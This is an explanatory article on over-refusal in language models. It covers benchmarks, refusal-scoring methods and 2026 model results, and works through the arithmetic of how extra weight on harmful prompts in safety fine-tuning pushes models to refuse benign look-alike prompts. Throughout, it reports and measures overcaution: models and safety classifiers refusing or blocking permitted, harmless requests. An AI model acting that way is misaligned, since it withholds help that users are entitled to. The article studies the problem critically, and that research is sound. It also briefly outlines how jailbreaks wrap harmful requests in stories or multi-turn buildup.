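# Over-refusal caused by upweighting high-harm prompts in safety fine-tuning

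## What is over-refusal, and how is it measured?

Over-refusal is a language model's refusal of a harmless request. A chatbot should decline to answer "How do I kill a person?", but if the question is "How do I kill a Python process?", it should explain how to stop a stuck program. The second question is a benign look-alike of the first, and some models wrongly refuse it too. Researchers also call this error false refusal or exaggerated safety. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023), an early test of whether models refuse safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones, uses the latter term. The problem can grow when developers give harmful prompts extra weight in training.

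Safety fine-tuning is the training, after pretraining, that teaches a model to handle harmful requests safely. Pretraining on a large body of text leaves a model that will continue almost any text plausibly, including dangerous instructions. Developers mainly use two methods to change this. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair each prompt with an example answer, usually a refusal if the prompt is harmful, and train the model to make that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more frequent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer, which helps them follow the company's safety policies. Neither method gives a model a complete definition of harm, so it has to generalize from the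 cases it was trained on to new prompts.

Jailbreaks give developers a continuing reason to focus heavily on harmful cases. OpenAI defines a jailbreak as an adversarial prompt designed to circumvent refusal training and elicit harmful assistance. A user whose plain request is refused can wrap it in a story, claim a professional need, or build up to it over several messages. Attackers can try many wordings and need only one that works. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test reflects this asymmetry, because at a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all *n*.

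### Two errors and their rates

A model can go wrong by answering a harmful prompt or by refusing a benign one. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, write the two rates as conditional probabilities:

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{benign prompt})$$

$$\text{harmful compliance rate} = P(\text{unsafe answer} \mid \text{harmful prompt})$$

Over-refusal is measured by the refusal rate on benign prompts, and one minus that rate is the compliance rate. Jailbreak researchers usually use the term "attack success rate" for the share of harmful prompts that a model complies with.

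Neither the attack success rate nor the over-refusal rate is meaningful without the other. A program that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" has an attack success rate of zero but an over-refusal rate of 100%. A model that never refuses anything has an over-refusal rate of zero, even though it also complies with harmful requests.

Some real models come close to these caricatures. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models, most of them now a few years old. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of toxic ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% and gave unsafe answers to 0.30%. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures (0.80% and 0.16%), and Airavata-7B did badly on both (40.70% and 11.70%). Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.032).

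That correlation compares finished models from different developers, who used different data and had different levels of skill. Across such models, a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee safety. But the correlation doesn't show what happens to a single model when its developer gives harmful prompts more weight in fine-tuning. That model may well comply with fewer harmful requests as it refuses more harmless ones, even though the comparison across developers shows no relationship between the two error rates.

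Some papers fold both rates into one number. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of over-refusal in models that take audio input, uses a harmonic mean of the true-refusal rate (TRR, the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses) and the compliance rate on benign prompts, with ORR for the over-refusal rate:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \cdot TRR \cdot (1 - ORR)}{TRR + (1 - ORR)}$$

A model scores zero if it refuses every prompt or none of them. One that refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 30% of benign ones scores about 0.79.

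*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines the errors on XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts into a single rate, counting each prompt equally. A model that refuses everything is then wrong on 56% of prompts, while one that answers everything is wrong on 44%. The model that answers everything scores better only because the test contains more safe prompts. Reporting the error rates for safe and unsafe prompts separately avoids this problem.

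### The test sets

Benign prompts that don't resemble harmful ones are a weak test of over-refusal, because most models answer nearly all of them. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused 2.80% of the prompts in BOLD, a collection of mostly harmless openings drawn from Wikipedia, but 11.12% of the benign prompts in OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones. Researchers have therefore built test sets from such look-alikes, and the way they built each one limits what it can detect.

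XSTest is the oldest over-refusal benchmark in common use. Its handwritten prompts include safe questions about how to "blow up" a balloon and about Harry Potter's criminal history. Its strength is that it matches safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar form, so a model that reacts only to vocabulary will either refuse safe prompts or answer unsafe ones. However, it has only 250 safe prompts, so a single refusal moves the score by 0.4 percentage points. The prompts are also simple, and a model can pass most of them once it has learned that violent verbs are harmless when applied to things like processes and balloons. OKTest, which Shi and colleagues published in 2024, has about 300 safe questions that resemble harmful ones, and it has the same limits.

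Later projects automated the writing. For *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote harmful seed prompts and rewrote them into requests that only sound harmful, and other models voted on which results were safe. This produced about 80,000 prompts in ten categories. A much smaller "hard" subset contains prompts that strong models tended to refuse, and only this subset still separates current models. PHTest (An and colleagues, 2024) has 3,260 machine-generated prompts. Unlike the other benchmarks, it separately labels "controversial" prompts, whose harmlessness is debatable, so a tester can count refusals of clearly safe requests without including the doubtful ones.

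The main part of CoCoNot (Brahman and colleagues, 2024) covers many kinds of request that a model should not simply carry out, including unsafe requests, questions that rest on false assumptions, and questions that lack needed information. A contrast set contains similar-looking prompts that a model should answer. It can reveal whether a model has become evasive in general, beyond the usual topics of weapons and drugs.

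WildJailbreak, which Jiang and colleagues released in 2024, has an adversarial benign split that places harmless requests inside the elaborate role-plays and cover stories jailbreakers use. No other dataset described here systematically tests how models respond to such prompts. A model trained heavily on jailbreaks may learn to refuse any prompt with this framing, even when the request is harmless, and a short question about Python processes would not reveal the problem. The evaluation data contains only 210 of these prompts, so a difference of a few points between two models may be noise.

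The most demanding of these sets is the test part of FalseReject. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, started from existing collections of toxic prompts and had a model extract the people, places, objects and concepts in them, along with the relations between these. From that material one model, the generator, writes a prompt that seems unsafe and is harmless. A second model, the discriminator, judges whether the prompt is truly unsafe. A pool of other models then tries to answer it, and the prompt survives only if at least one of them refuses. A last model checks that the survivor really is benign; if it is not, the generator tries again with the discriminator's comments in hand. For the test set, human annotators then picked out the prompts that looked sensitive but that a model could answer safely, given enough context. About 1,100 prompts in 44 categories came through.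 (The project also has a training set, which puts the same kind of prompt to use as a remedy.)

Across the same group of models, Zhang and colleagues measured average refusal rates of 6.20% on OR-Bench as a whole, 12.10% on XSTest, 14.00% on PHTest, 19.75% on OKTest and 40.46% on FalseReject. The FalseReject rate is high partly because the set contains only prompts that some model had already refused. Like stress test results, these rates are useful for comparing two models, or one model before and after a change in training, on the same prompts, but they don't estimate how often an ordinary user meets a refusal.

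### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The cheapest way to sort a model's replies to the test prompts into refusals and answers is to search them for stock phrases. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a typical list, which includes "I cannot", "I'm not able" and "It is not appropriate". This method is fast and exactly repeatable, but it can mistake an answer for a refusal when a model apologises first and then answers the question in full. It also misses refusals that use no phrase on the list. For example, Röttger and colleagues found that one set-up of Llama 2 avoided the balloon question, and others like it, by claiming that they were "not meaningful".

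The effect of the scoring method depends on the model. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six production models 7,664 benign, controversial and harmful prompts and scored the replies with both phrase matching and judge models. Phrase matching overstated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate, at 32.8% compared with the judges' 20.9%. It understated Claude Opus 5's rate, at 7.0% compared with 11.5%, because Opus 5 words its refusals conversationally. The gap between the two models was therefore about 26 points by phrase matching but about 9 by the judges' scores.

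The same weakness can also affect comparisons of one model before and after fine-tuning. If the training changes how the model phrases its refusals, the measured rate will shift even when the model refuses the same prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes that base models, which have had no instruction training, do not reliably produce the standard refusal phrases.

A variant skips the replies and reads the model's probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds up the probability that the model assigns to each refusal in a fixed set *S*:

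$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in S} P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* a refusal, and θ the model's parameters. The probability of each refusal is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. This measure can detect a drift towards refusal before any reply changes, so it is useful for studying training. It still relies on a fixed list of phrases and requires access to the model's probabilities.

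Safety classifiers, which many papers use to measure attack success, are unsuited to measuring over-refusal. A polite refusal of a harmless question contains nothing dangerous, so a classifier correctly labels it "safe" and the over-refusal isn't counted. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* used Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier, to measure over-refusal in several versions of Google's Gemma model. For the fine-tuned versions, the classifier usually detected less over-refusal than phrase matching did.

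Most recent work uses a judge model that reads each prompt and reply and picks a label. Judges can recognise unfamiliar refusals, but they need definitions, which vary. The OR-Bench judge prompt, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reuses word for word, has three labels (direct answer, direct refusal, indirect refusal) and counts both kinds of refusal. Jordan's rubric has four labels, which are complied, partial, refused, and one for replies that only ask for clarification. Under that rubric, offering to do a different task is a refusal, but framing the same task differently is compliance. Zhang and colleagues use direct refusal, full compliance and "safe partial compliance", which covers replies that engage with the request but avoid anything harmful.

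Papers score partial compliance differently, and the choice can change a result considerably. Zhang and colleagues report both a plain compliance rate and a "useful safety rate", which counts partial compliance as a success on benign prompts. DeepSeek-R1's compliance rate was 87.53%, and its useful safety rate was 99.66%. By contrast, the XSTest formula in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* counts partial refusals of safe prompts as errors.

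Judge models appear fairly reliable at identifying refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different model families and found that over-refusal figures were similar for both, while figures for harmful compliance varied substantially. Jordan labelled 100 replies by hand, most chosen because they looked hard to classify. On the 89 replies where two judge models agreed, they matched Jordan's label 91% of the time. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges labelled the reply a refusal and Jordan labelled it an answer. This was a small sample with one annotator, but it suggests that judge-based refusal rates, if biased, are slightly too high.

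Models sample their replies, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Jordan took every refused prompt from outside the harmful sets and gave it to the same model four more times. The share of these prompts that then drew a mix of refusals and answers ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it rose above 20% for every model under looser counting rules. A small difference between two models on a single run through a small test set is therefore weak evidence that one refuses more than the other.

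### Disputed labels near the boundary

All of this assumes that the prompts labelled harmless are harmless. The Python process prompt clearly is, but other cases are harder to judge. In one example that Cui and colleagues take from OpenAI, a user claims to run a small shop and asks which common shoplifting tricks to watch for. Cui and colleagues expect a model to answer. The answer would be just as useful to a shoplifter, and only the claim to own a shop, which the model cannot check, distinguishes the two users.

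Zhang and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to ambiguity. Many prompts have both a safe and an unsafe reading, and their annotators marked a prompt as answerable if a model could respond safely given sufficient context. This standard is reasonable, but it makes the label depend on context that the prompt may not supply. A model that refuses such a prompt may be overcautious, or it may have interpreted the prompt in its unsafe sense.

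PHTest labels its prompts as harmless or controversial, which shows how much the controversial ones affect the measured refusal rate. In Jordan's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 5.7% of the harmless prompts and 20.1% of the controversial ones, while GPT-5 mini refused 2.3% and 10.2%. If a benchmark mixed the two kinds, its refusal rate would depend heavily on the proportion of each.

Researchers keep a benchmark difficult by retaining the prompts that models refuse. This concentrates labelling mistakes, because models refuse borderline prompts, including those mislabelled as benign, more often than clearly benign ones. Human review, as used for FalseReject, removes some of these mistakes. The right refusal rate on the hardest sets is probably not zero, so a drop from 20% to 5% could remove some refusals that a careful person would want to keep.

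It is also unclear which responses should count as harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the model declined to name an injection dose for an illegal drug and then explained how to make injecting safer. The company's deliberately strict grading flagged many such replies for their procedural detail, though many of them also discouraged drug use. A public health worker might have judged them acceptable.

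### Where leading models stood in late 2026

In 2023, Röttger and colleagues found substantial exaggerated safety in several of the best models at the time. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the FalseReject test prompts. But the developers' latest reported refusal rates for benign prompts are close to zero.

Anthropic's September 2026 card gives results for prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The company tested each model through its programming interface (API) without a system prompt, and again on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. Anthropic switched off its production classifiers for the tests. The harmless response rate in the table is the share of harmful prompts for which the reply did not facilitate the harm.

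| Model | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai | Harmless response rate, API | Harmless response rate, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

In each row, the system prompt made the model safer on harmful prompts but also made it refuse more benign ones. For Fable 5.1, over-refusal rose by only about a third of a percentage point, while the harmless response rate rose by nearly five points. Training may not produce the same trade-off as a system prompt. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had both the lowest over-refusal rate and the lowest harmless response rate of the four models. Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable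 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so these figures are one version old.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely and legitimate ones more helpfully than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. It also says the model is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats to its answers. OpenAI published a chart of the three models' results on its own evaluations, so outsiders cannot compare those results with Anthropic's numbers.

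Independent results are less favorable. In August 2026, Jordan ran six models on the public test sets, with one reply per prompt, and counted a reply as a refusal only when two judge models from other companies both classified it as one. The table gives the percentage of benign prompts that each model refused.

| Test set (prompts) | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
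|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (250) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OKTest (300) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| CoCoNot (149) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| PHTest, harmless (2,027) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| OR-Bench-Hard (1,319) | 6.2 | 9.9 | 19.3 | 32.8 | 25.9 | 7.0 |
| FalseReject (1,187) | 15.7 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 45.2 | 36.7 | 15.2 |

XSTest, OKTest and CoCoNot no longer distinguish these models well. A score of 0.4% on XSTest is one refused prompt. Refusal rates still vary widely on OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, and the smaller, cheaper Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini refuse the most on both. Opus 5 refuses 0.09% of Anthropic's prompts and 15.7% of FalseReject's. Both rates can be accurate because Anthropic wrote prompts on sensitive subjects that are appropriate to answer, while FalseReject searched for prompts that cause refusals.

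Jordan's data also contain a hint that models that refuse more harmful requests refuse more harmless ones too. An outside classifier stopped few or no prompts for four of the six models, so their own refusals are easy to compare. From most to fewest refusals on FalseReject, the four rank Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 3 Flash. The order is the same on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where refusal rates run from 98.4% down to 82.2%. Four models are weak evidence, however, and Al Hasan and Biswas found no correlation in a larger, older sample.

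A growing share of the refusals users see comes from classifiers, separate programs that providers run to stop a request before or during the reply. Fine-tuning the model does not change these classifiers. On OR-Bench-Hard, a classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so Jordan attributes nearly three quarters of the combined figure to the classifier. Studies of fine-tuning have to measure the two separately to avoid attributing the classifier's effects to training.

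The second layer can inconvenience users more than the first. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, queries that triggered its safeguards went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some of the flagged requests would be harmless. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported higher rates in outside tests. The article says Artificial Analysis saw the fallback on roughly 8% of its benchmark tasks, most of them science questions, and Vals AI got refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. By August, Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5.1 raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's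 did at launch, but Anthropic still expects them to trigger more often than Opus 5's.

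## How does extra weight on harmful prompts move the line between answering and refusing?

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the training loss, which measures how far the model is from giving the desired answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on a prompt is the negative log-probability of its example answer. It is close to zero if the model already gives that answer a very high probability, and large if the probability is low. The same parameters handle harmful and benign prompts, so a change that makes the model refuse more harmful prompts can make it refuse more benign ones too. How far training goes in that direction depends on how much weight each kind of prompt has in the loss.

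Suppose that a fraction π of the training prompts are harmful and that the developer multiplies their loss by λ. With $L_{\text{harm}}$ and $L_{\text{benign}}$ as the average losses on the two kinds of prompt, the total is

$$L(\theta) = \lambda\,\pi\,L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + (1-\pi)\,L_{\text{benign}}(\theta)$$

Only the ratio of the two coefficients affects which parameters θ minimize this total. That ratio is the harm weight:

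$$w = \frac{\lambda\,\pi}{1-\pi}$$

A balanced dataset with no multiplier has a harm weight *w* of 1. A dataset with ten harmful prompts for every benign one has a weight of 10, and so does a balanced dataset with a multiplier of 10. If the data consist only of harmful prompts paired with refusals, the weight is infinite, and a model that refused everything would fit them perfectly. In reinforcement learning, the weight also depends on the scores. If a grader deducts ten points for a harmful answer and one point for a needless refusal, *w* is 10 on a balanced set of prompts.

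### Four ways to raise the harm weight

Developers can raise *w* directly, by increasing the share of harmful prompts or by multiplying their loss. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the two methods give the same objective when every training step uses the whole dataset, because counting an example twice is the same as doubling its loss.

The two methods differ in real training because each step uses a small random batch. A rare group with a large multiplier appears in few batches but changes the parameters a lot when it does, while sampling the group more often produces smaller, steadier changes. Li and colleagues trained translation models on languages with very unequal amounts of data. Sampling the rare language more often cut the variance in gradient size between batches from 2.25 to 0.62. The model learned that language faster but also overfitted it more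 easily. In a short training run, repeating the harmful prompts may therefore have a larger effect than a multiplier with the same nominal weight.

Hard-example mining also increases the weight on harmful prompts, though less obviously. Choosing some prompts and dropping others amounts to giving them weights of one and zero, a point that *DataFlex* (2026), a framework for adjusting training data during a run, credits to earlier work by Zhao and colleagues. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) drew 64 replies from Llama-3-8B to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and recorded the fraction that judge models found harmful. More than half of the prompts (2,607) never produced a harmful reply. Training on these would change little, because the model already handles them safely. Replacing them with prompts that do produce harmful replies makes the harmful part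 of the loss larger, so it has more influence on the parameters. This raises the effective weight on harmful prompts even though their share of the data and the nominal weight *w* stay the same.

A worst-case objective also does this, by replacing the average loss with the loss on the cases where the model does worst. One version uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR at level α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) recommends it for language models because their most damaging outputs are rare and an average can hide them. A standard formula, which Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, state for rewards, looks like this for losses:

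$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

At the minimum, η is the cutoff that separates the worst fraction α of losses from the rest. Losses below the cutoff drop out of the formula, and the excess above it is multiplied by 1/α.

The factor 1/α is easiest to see by counting. Take 1,000 prompts and α = 0.1. CVaR is then the sum of the 100 largest losses divided by 100, while the ordinary average is the sum of all the losses divided by 1,000. Written as an average over all *n* prompts, CVaR is

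$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1/\alpha & \text{for the worst } \alpha n \text{ prompts} \\ 0 & \text{for the others} \end{cases}$$

Each of the 100 worst prompts therefore gets a weight of 10, and the other 900 get a weight of 0. At α = 0.01, the 10 worst prompts each get a weight of 100, and at α = 1, CVaR is the average over all prompts. The set of worst prompts changes as the model learns, so the weights change during training. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, picked their hard prompts once, before training.

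The worst cases can also be replies, as in Liu and colleagues' method, which uses the worst fraction (α) of a model's possible replies to each prompt. They suggest a small α for uses such as medical or legal advice and a larger one for casual conversation, where too much caution can make a model less helpful.

Group distributionally robust optimization is the other main version. The developer divides the examples into groups, and training minimizes the loss of whichever group is worst off:

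$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_g}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big]$$

$P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group *g*. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gave a practical algorithm for this. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it exponentially with the group's loss, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then scales each group's contribution to the model update by that group's weight. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the groups are bins of prompts of similar difficulty.

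CVaR and group robust training raise the harm weight only when the worst cases are harmful prompts. This is always true if the loss measures only harm or if every group is a type of attack. An objective that also counts refused benign prompts among the worst cases can shift weight to those prompts instead.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) treats all reweighting methods as one family. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss.) At each training step, each method assigns every example a weight and reduces the weighted average loss. The methods differ in how they choose the weights and in whether the weights change during training.

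### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a model gives each prompt a danger score and refuses every prompt that scores above a threshold *t*. The scores for each kind of prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score is 2 for harmful prompts, −2 for plain benign prompts, and −0.5 for benign look-alikes. The training data contain equal numbers of harmful and plain benign prompts, but no look-alikes.

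Real models have no such single score, but there is some evidence for placing look-alikes in the middle. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) projected several models' internal representations of harmful prompts, benign prompts and look-alikes from OR-Bench onto two dimensions. The three types of prompt formed distinct clusters, with the look-alikes often near the border between the other two. A two-dimensional projection discards most of the information in a representation, so this result supports the general picture but not the particular numbers.

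Training picks the threshold with the lowest weighted error. If Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, that error is

$$C(t) = w\,\Phi(t-2) + \Phi(-2-t)$$

The first term is the share of harmful prompts that score below the threshold, times the harm weight. The second is the share of plain benign prompts that score above it. Lowering the threshold slightly catches a few more harmful prompts and refuses a few more benign ones. At the best threshold the gain and the cost are equal, so the weighted height of the harmful curve equals the height of the benign curve:

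$$w\,e^{-(t-2)^2/2} = e^{-(t+2)^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and expanding the squares gives ln *w* = −4*t*, and so

$$t^* = -\frac{\ln w}{4}$$

The table shows the resulting error rates.

| Harm weight *w* | Threshold | Harmful prompts missed | Look-alikes refused | Plain benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.3% | 31% | 2.3% |
| 10 | −0.58 | 0.5% | 53% | 7.7% |
| 100 | −1.15 | 0.1% | 74% | 20% |

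When the weight rises from 1 to 10, the model refuses fewer than two more harmful prompts in every hundred, but 22 more harmless look-alikes in every hundred. When it rises from 10 to 100, the model refuses another 21 look-alikes per hundred, but less than 0.5 more harmful prompts per hundred. Each tenfold increase moves the threshold by the same distance, but each time there are fewer harmful prompts in the region it crosses.

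Look-alikes account for most of the extra refusals of harmless prompts, partly because they are concentrated near the threshold. A small shift in the threshold changes the outcome only for prompts that score very close to it. At *w* = 1, look-alikes are about 6.5 times as dense there as either harmful or plain benign prompts. They are about 27 times as dense as harmful prompts at *w* = 10, and about 116 times at *w* = 100. By *w* = 100, the threshold has also moved well into the range where plain benign prompts score, so refusals of those are rising quickly too.

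Look-alikes are also missing from the training data. *C*(*t*) has no term for them, so the best threshold is the same whether the model refuses none of them or all of them. Even at *w* = 1, the model refuses 31% of them. Training without look-alikes therefore causes over-refusal even when the weights are balanced, and extra harm weight makes it worse.

The same arithmetic applies if the model outputs a probability of refusing instead of a yes or no. For a prompt with score *x*, the probability that minimizes the weighted log-loss satisfies

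$$\ln\frac{P(\text{refuse})}{P(\text{answer})} = 4x + \ln w$$

Extra weight adds the same constant to the log-odds of refusal for every prompt. A weight of 10 multiplies the odds by 10, which raises a 1% chance of refusal to 9% and a 30% chance to 81%. Prompts the model was already unsure about therefore change the most.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments, separates two quantities. Discriminability, *d′*, is the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. In the example, raising the harm weight changes *c* but leaves *d′* for harmful and plain benign prompts at 4, so the model becomes more likely to refuse without getting better at recognizing harm.

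*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured willingness to refuse and discriminability in 13 models under different system prompts. Every model was more willing to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. The average criterion, which is lower when a model is more willing to refuse, was 0.302 under the refusal prompts and 0.553 under the answering prompts. Discriminability varied much less. It was 2.46 under prompts that stressed answering and 2.25 under prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. Both values are close to the distance of 2.5 between harmful prompts and look-alikes in the example, and the safe prompts here were also look-alikes, taken from XSTest. The study varied system prompts rather than training weights, and it tested the three proprietary models on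 only about 30 requests each. But it shows that a model's willingness to refuse can shift a good deal while its ability to tell prompts apart barely improves.

Fine-tuning can improve the score itself, which a system prompt mostly didn't do in that experiment. If training moves the scores of harmful prompts and look-alikes further apart, both error rates can fall together, but a larger *w* does not by itself create that separation.

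The experiment by Gupta and colleagues is a rough real-world counterpart to the example. They trained Llama-3-8B on the harder half of their usable jailbreak prompts, with no benign prompts. The attack success rate on unseen jailbreaks fell from 11.5% to 2.1%. Refusals of plain benign prompts rose from 4.5% to 32.0%, and refusals of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks rose from 22.4% to 83.8%. The harm weight was infinite by the formula above, but the model still answered about two thirds of the plain benign prompts because it had answered nearly all of them before the training, which was too short to undo that completely.

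### When loss weights stop mattering

In the worked example the curves overlap, so every threshold makes some errors and the weight determines which kind. A large neural network is much more flexible than a single threshold and can often classify every training example correctly, so there is no trade-off among those examples. If the loss is close to zero on both harmful and benign training prompts, multiplying part of it by ten makes little difference.

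Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how class weights affect image and text classifiers. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the effect had disappeared for most weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test picture, about the same as the 78% agreement between models trained with identical class weights but different random starting points.

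The logarithm in the worked example helps explain why. A weight of 10 shifts the log-odds by about 2.3. Once a network can separate its training data, further training keeps making it more confident, and its log-odds on those examples grow without limit, so a fixed shift of 2.3 has less and less effect on where the boundary lies. In simple linear networks, the boundary ends up midway between the closest examples of the two classes, whatever the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

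L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, stops the log-odds from growing indefinitely. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' influence. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but doesn't penalize large parameters, did not.

The same problem affects worst-case training. Zhai and colleagues proved that, with a squared-error loss and long enough training, any method in their reweighting family brings linear models and very wide networks to nearly the same solution as ordinary training. Regularization prevents this only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

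Sagawa and colleagues had already seen this in practice. One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictory pairs, so a model can learn to treat them as a sign of contradiction. It then misclassifies the rare pairs that contain such a word but don't contradict each other, much as a chatbot that treats "kill" as a sign of harm refuses harmless prompts. The table shows test accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, for this task and for another in which networks classified hair colour in photographs.

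| Task and training | Ordinary training | Group robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, trained to convergence | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Sentence pairs, stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% |
| Hair colour, trained to convergence | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Hair colour, strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |

Without strong regularization, the robust objective barely helped on either task. On the sentence task, a stronger L2 penalty did not help, but stopping training early did. Sagawa and colleagues also tried giving each group a fixed weight based on its rarity. On the sentence task, worst-group accuracy with these weights was 64.8% after tuning, slightly below the 66.4% from ordinary training. The fixed weights overemphasized the rare group, which reduced accuracy on other groups.

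### Short runs, repeated prompts and new prompts

Safety fine-tuning usually stops long before the effect of loss weights would fade. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to recognize paraphrases. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but the results took over 100 epochs to settle with the more extreme weights. Gupta and colleagues trained for a single epoch. Early stopping is a form of regularization, so a harm weight should still affect the model when such a short run ends. Weights also affect ordinary fine-tuning of language models. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) reports that a model keeps more of its earlier abilities when easy examples count for more. Hard-example mining instead gives more weight to difficult examples.

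The harm weight *w* doesn't by itself determine how much a model over-refuses. Two runs with the same *w* can produce different refusal rates if one trains longer, uses a stronger penalty on large parameters, or samples harmful prompts more often instead of multiplying their loss. Byrd and Lipton studied classifiers, not chatbots, so their 100 epochs are only a rough guide to when the weight's effect would fade in a language model.

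Longer training does not reliably correct this shift either, because the effect of the weights fades only if the training data contain both harmful and benign prompts. Without benign prompts, nothing in the data penalizes refusing more. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B for up to 12 epochs to refuse manipulative political requests. In the configuration that was safest on general harmfulness tests, the model's refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

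Multiplying the loss on existing examples and adding new examples also have different long-run effects. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the cat or dog pictures from the training set, the network's predictions shifted towards the class with more pictures, and reweighting the loss did not correct the shift. They suggest that the final boundary may depend on where the training examples lie and not on how heavily each one is weighted. Reweighting doesn't change where the examples lie, but new harmful prompts can fall in regions the old ones didn't cover, including near the look-alikes, and push the boundary outward there. New benign prompts in the same region can counteract that push.

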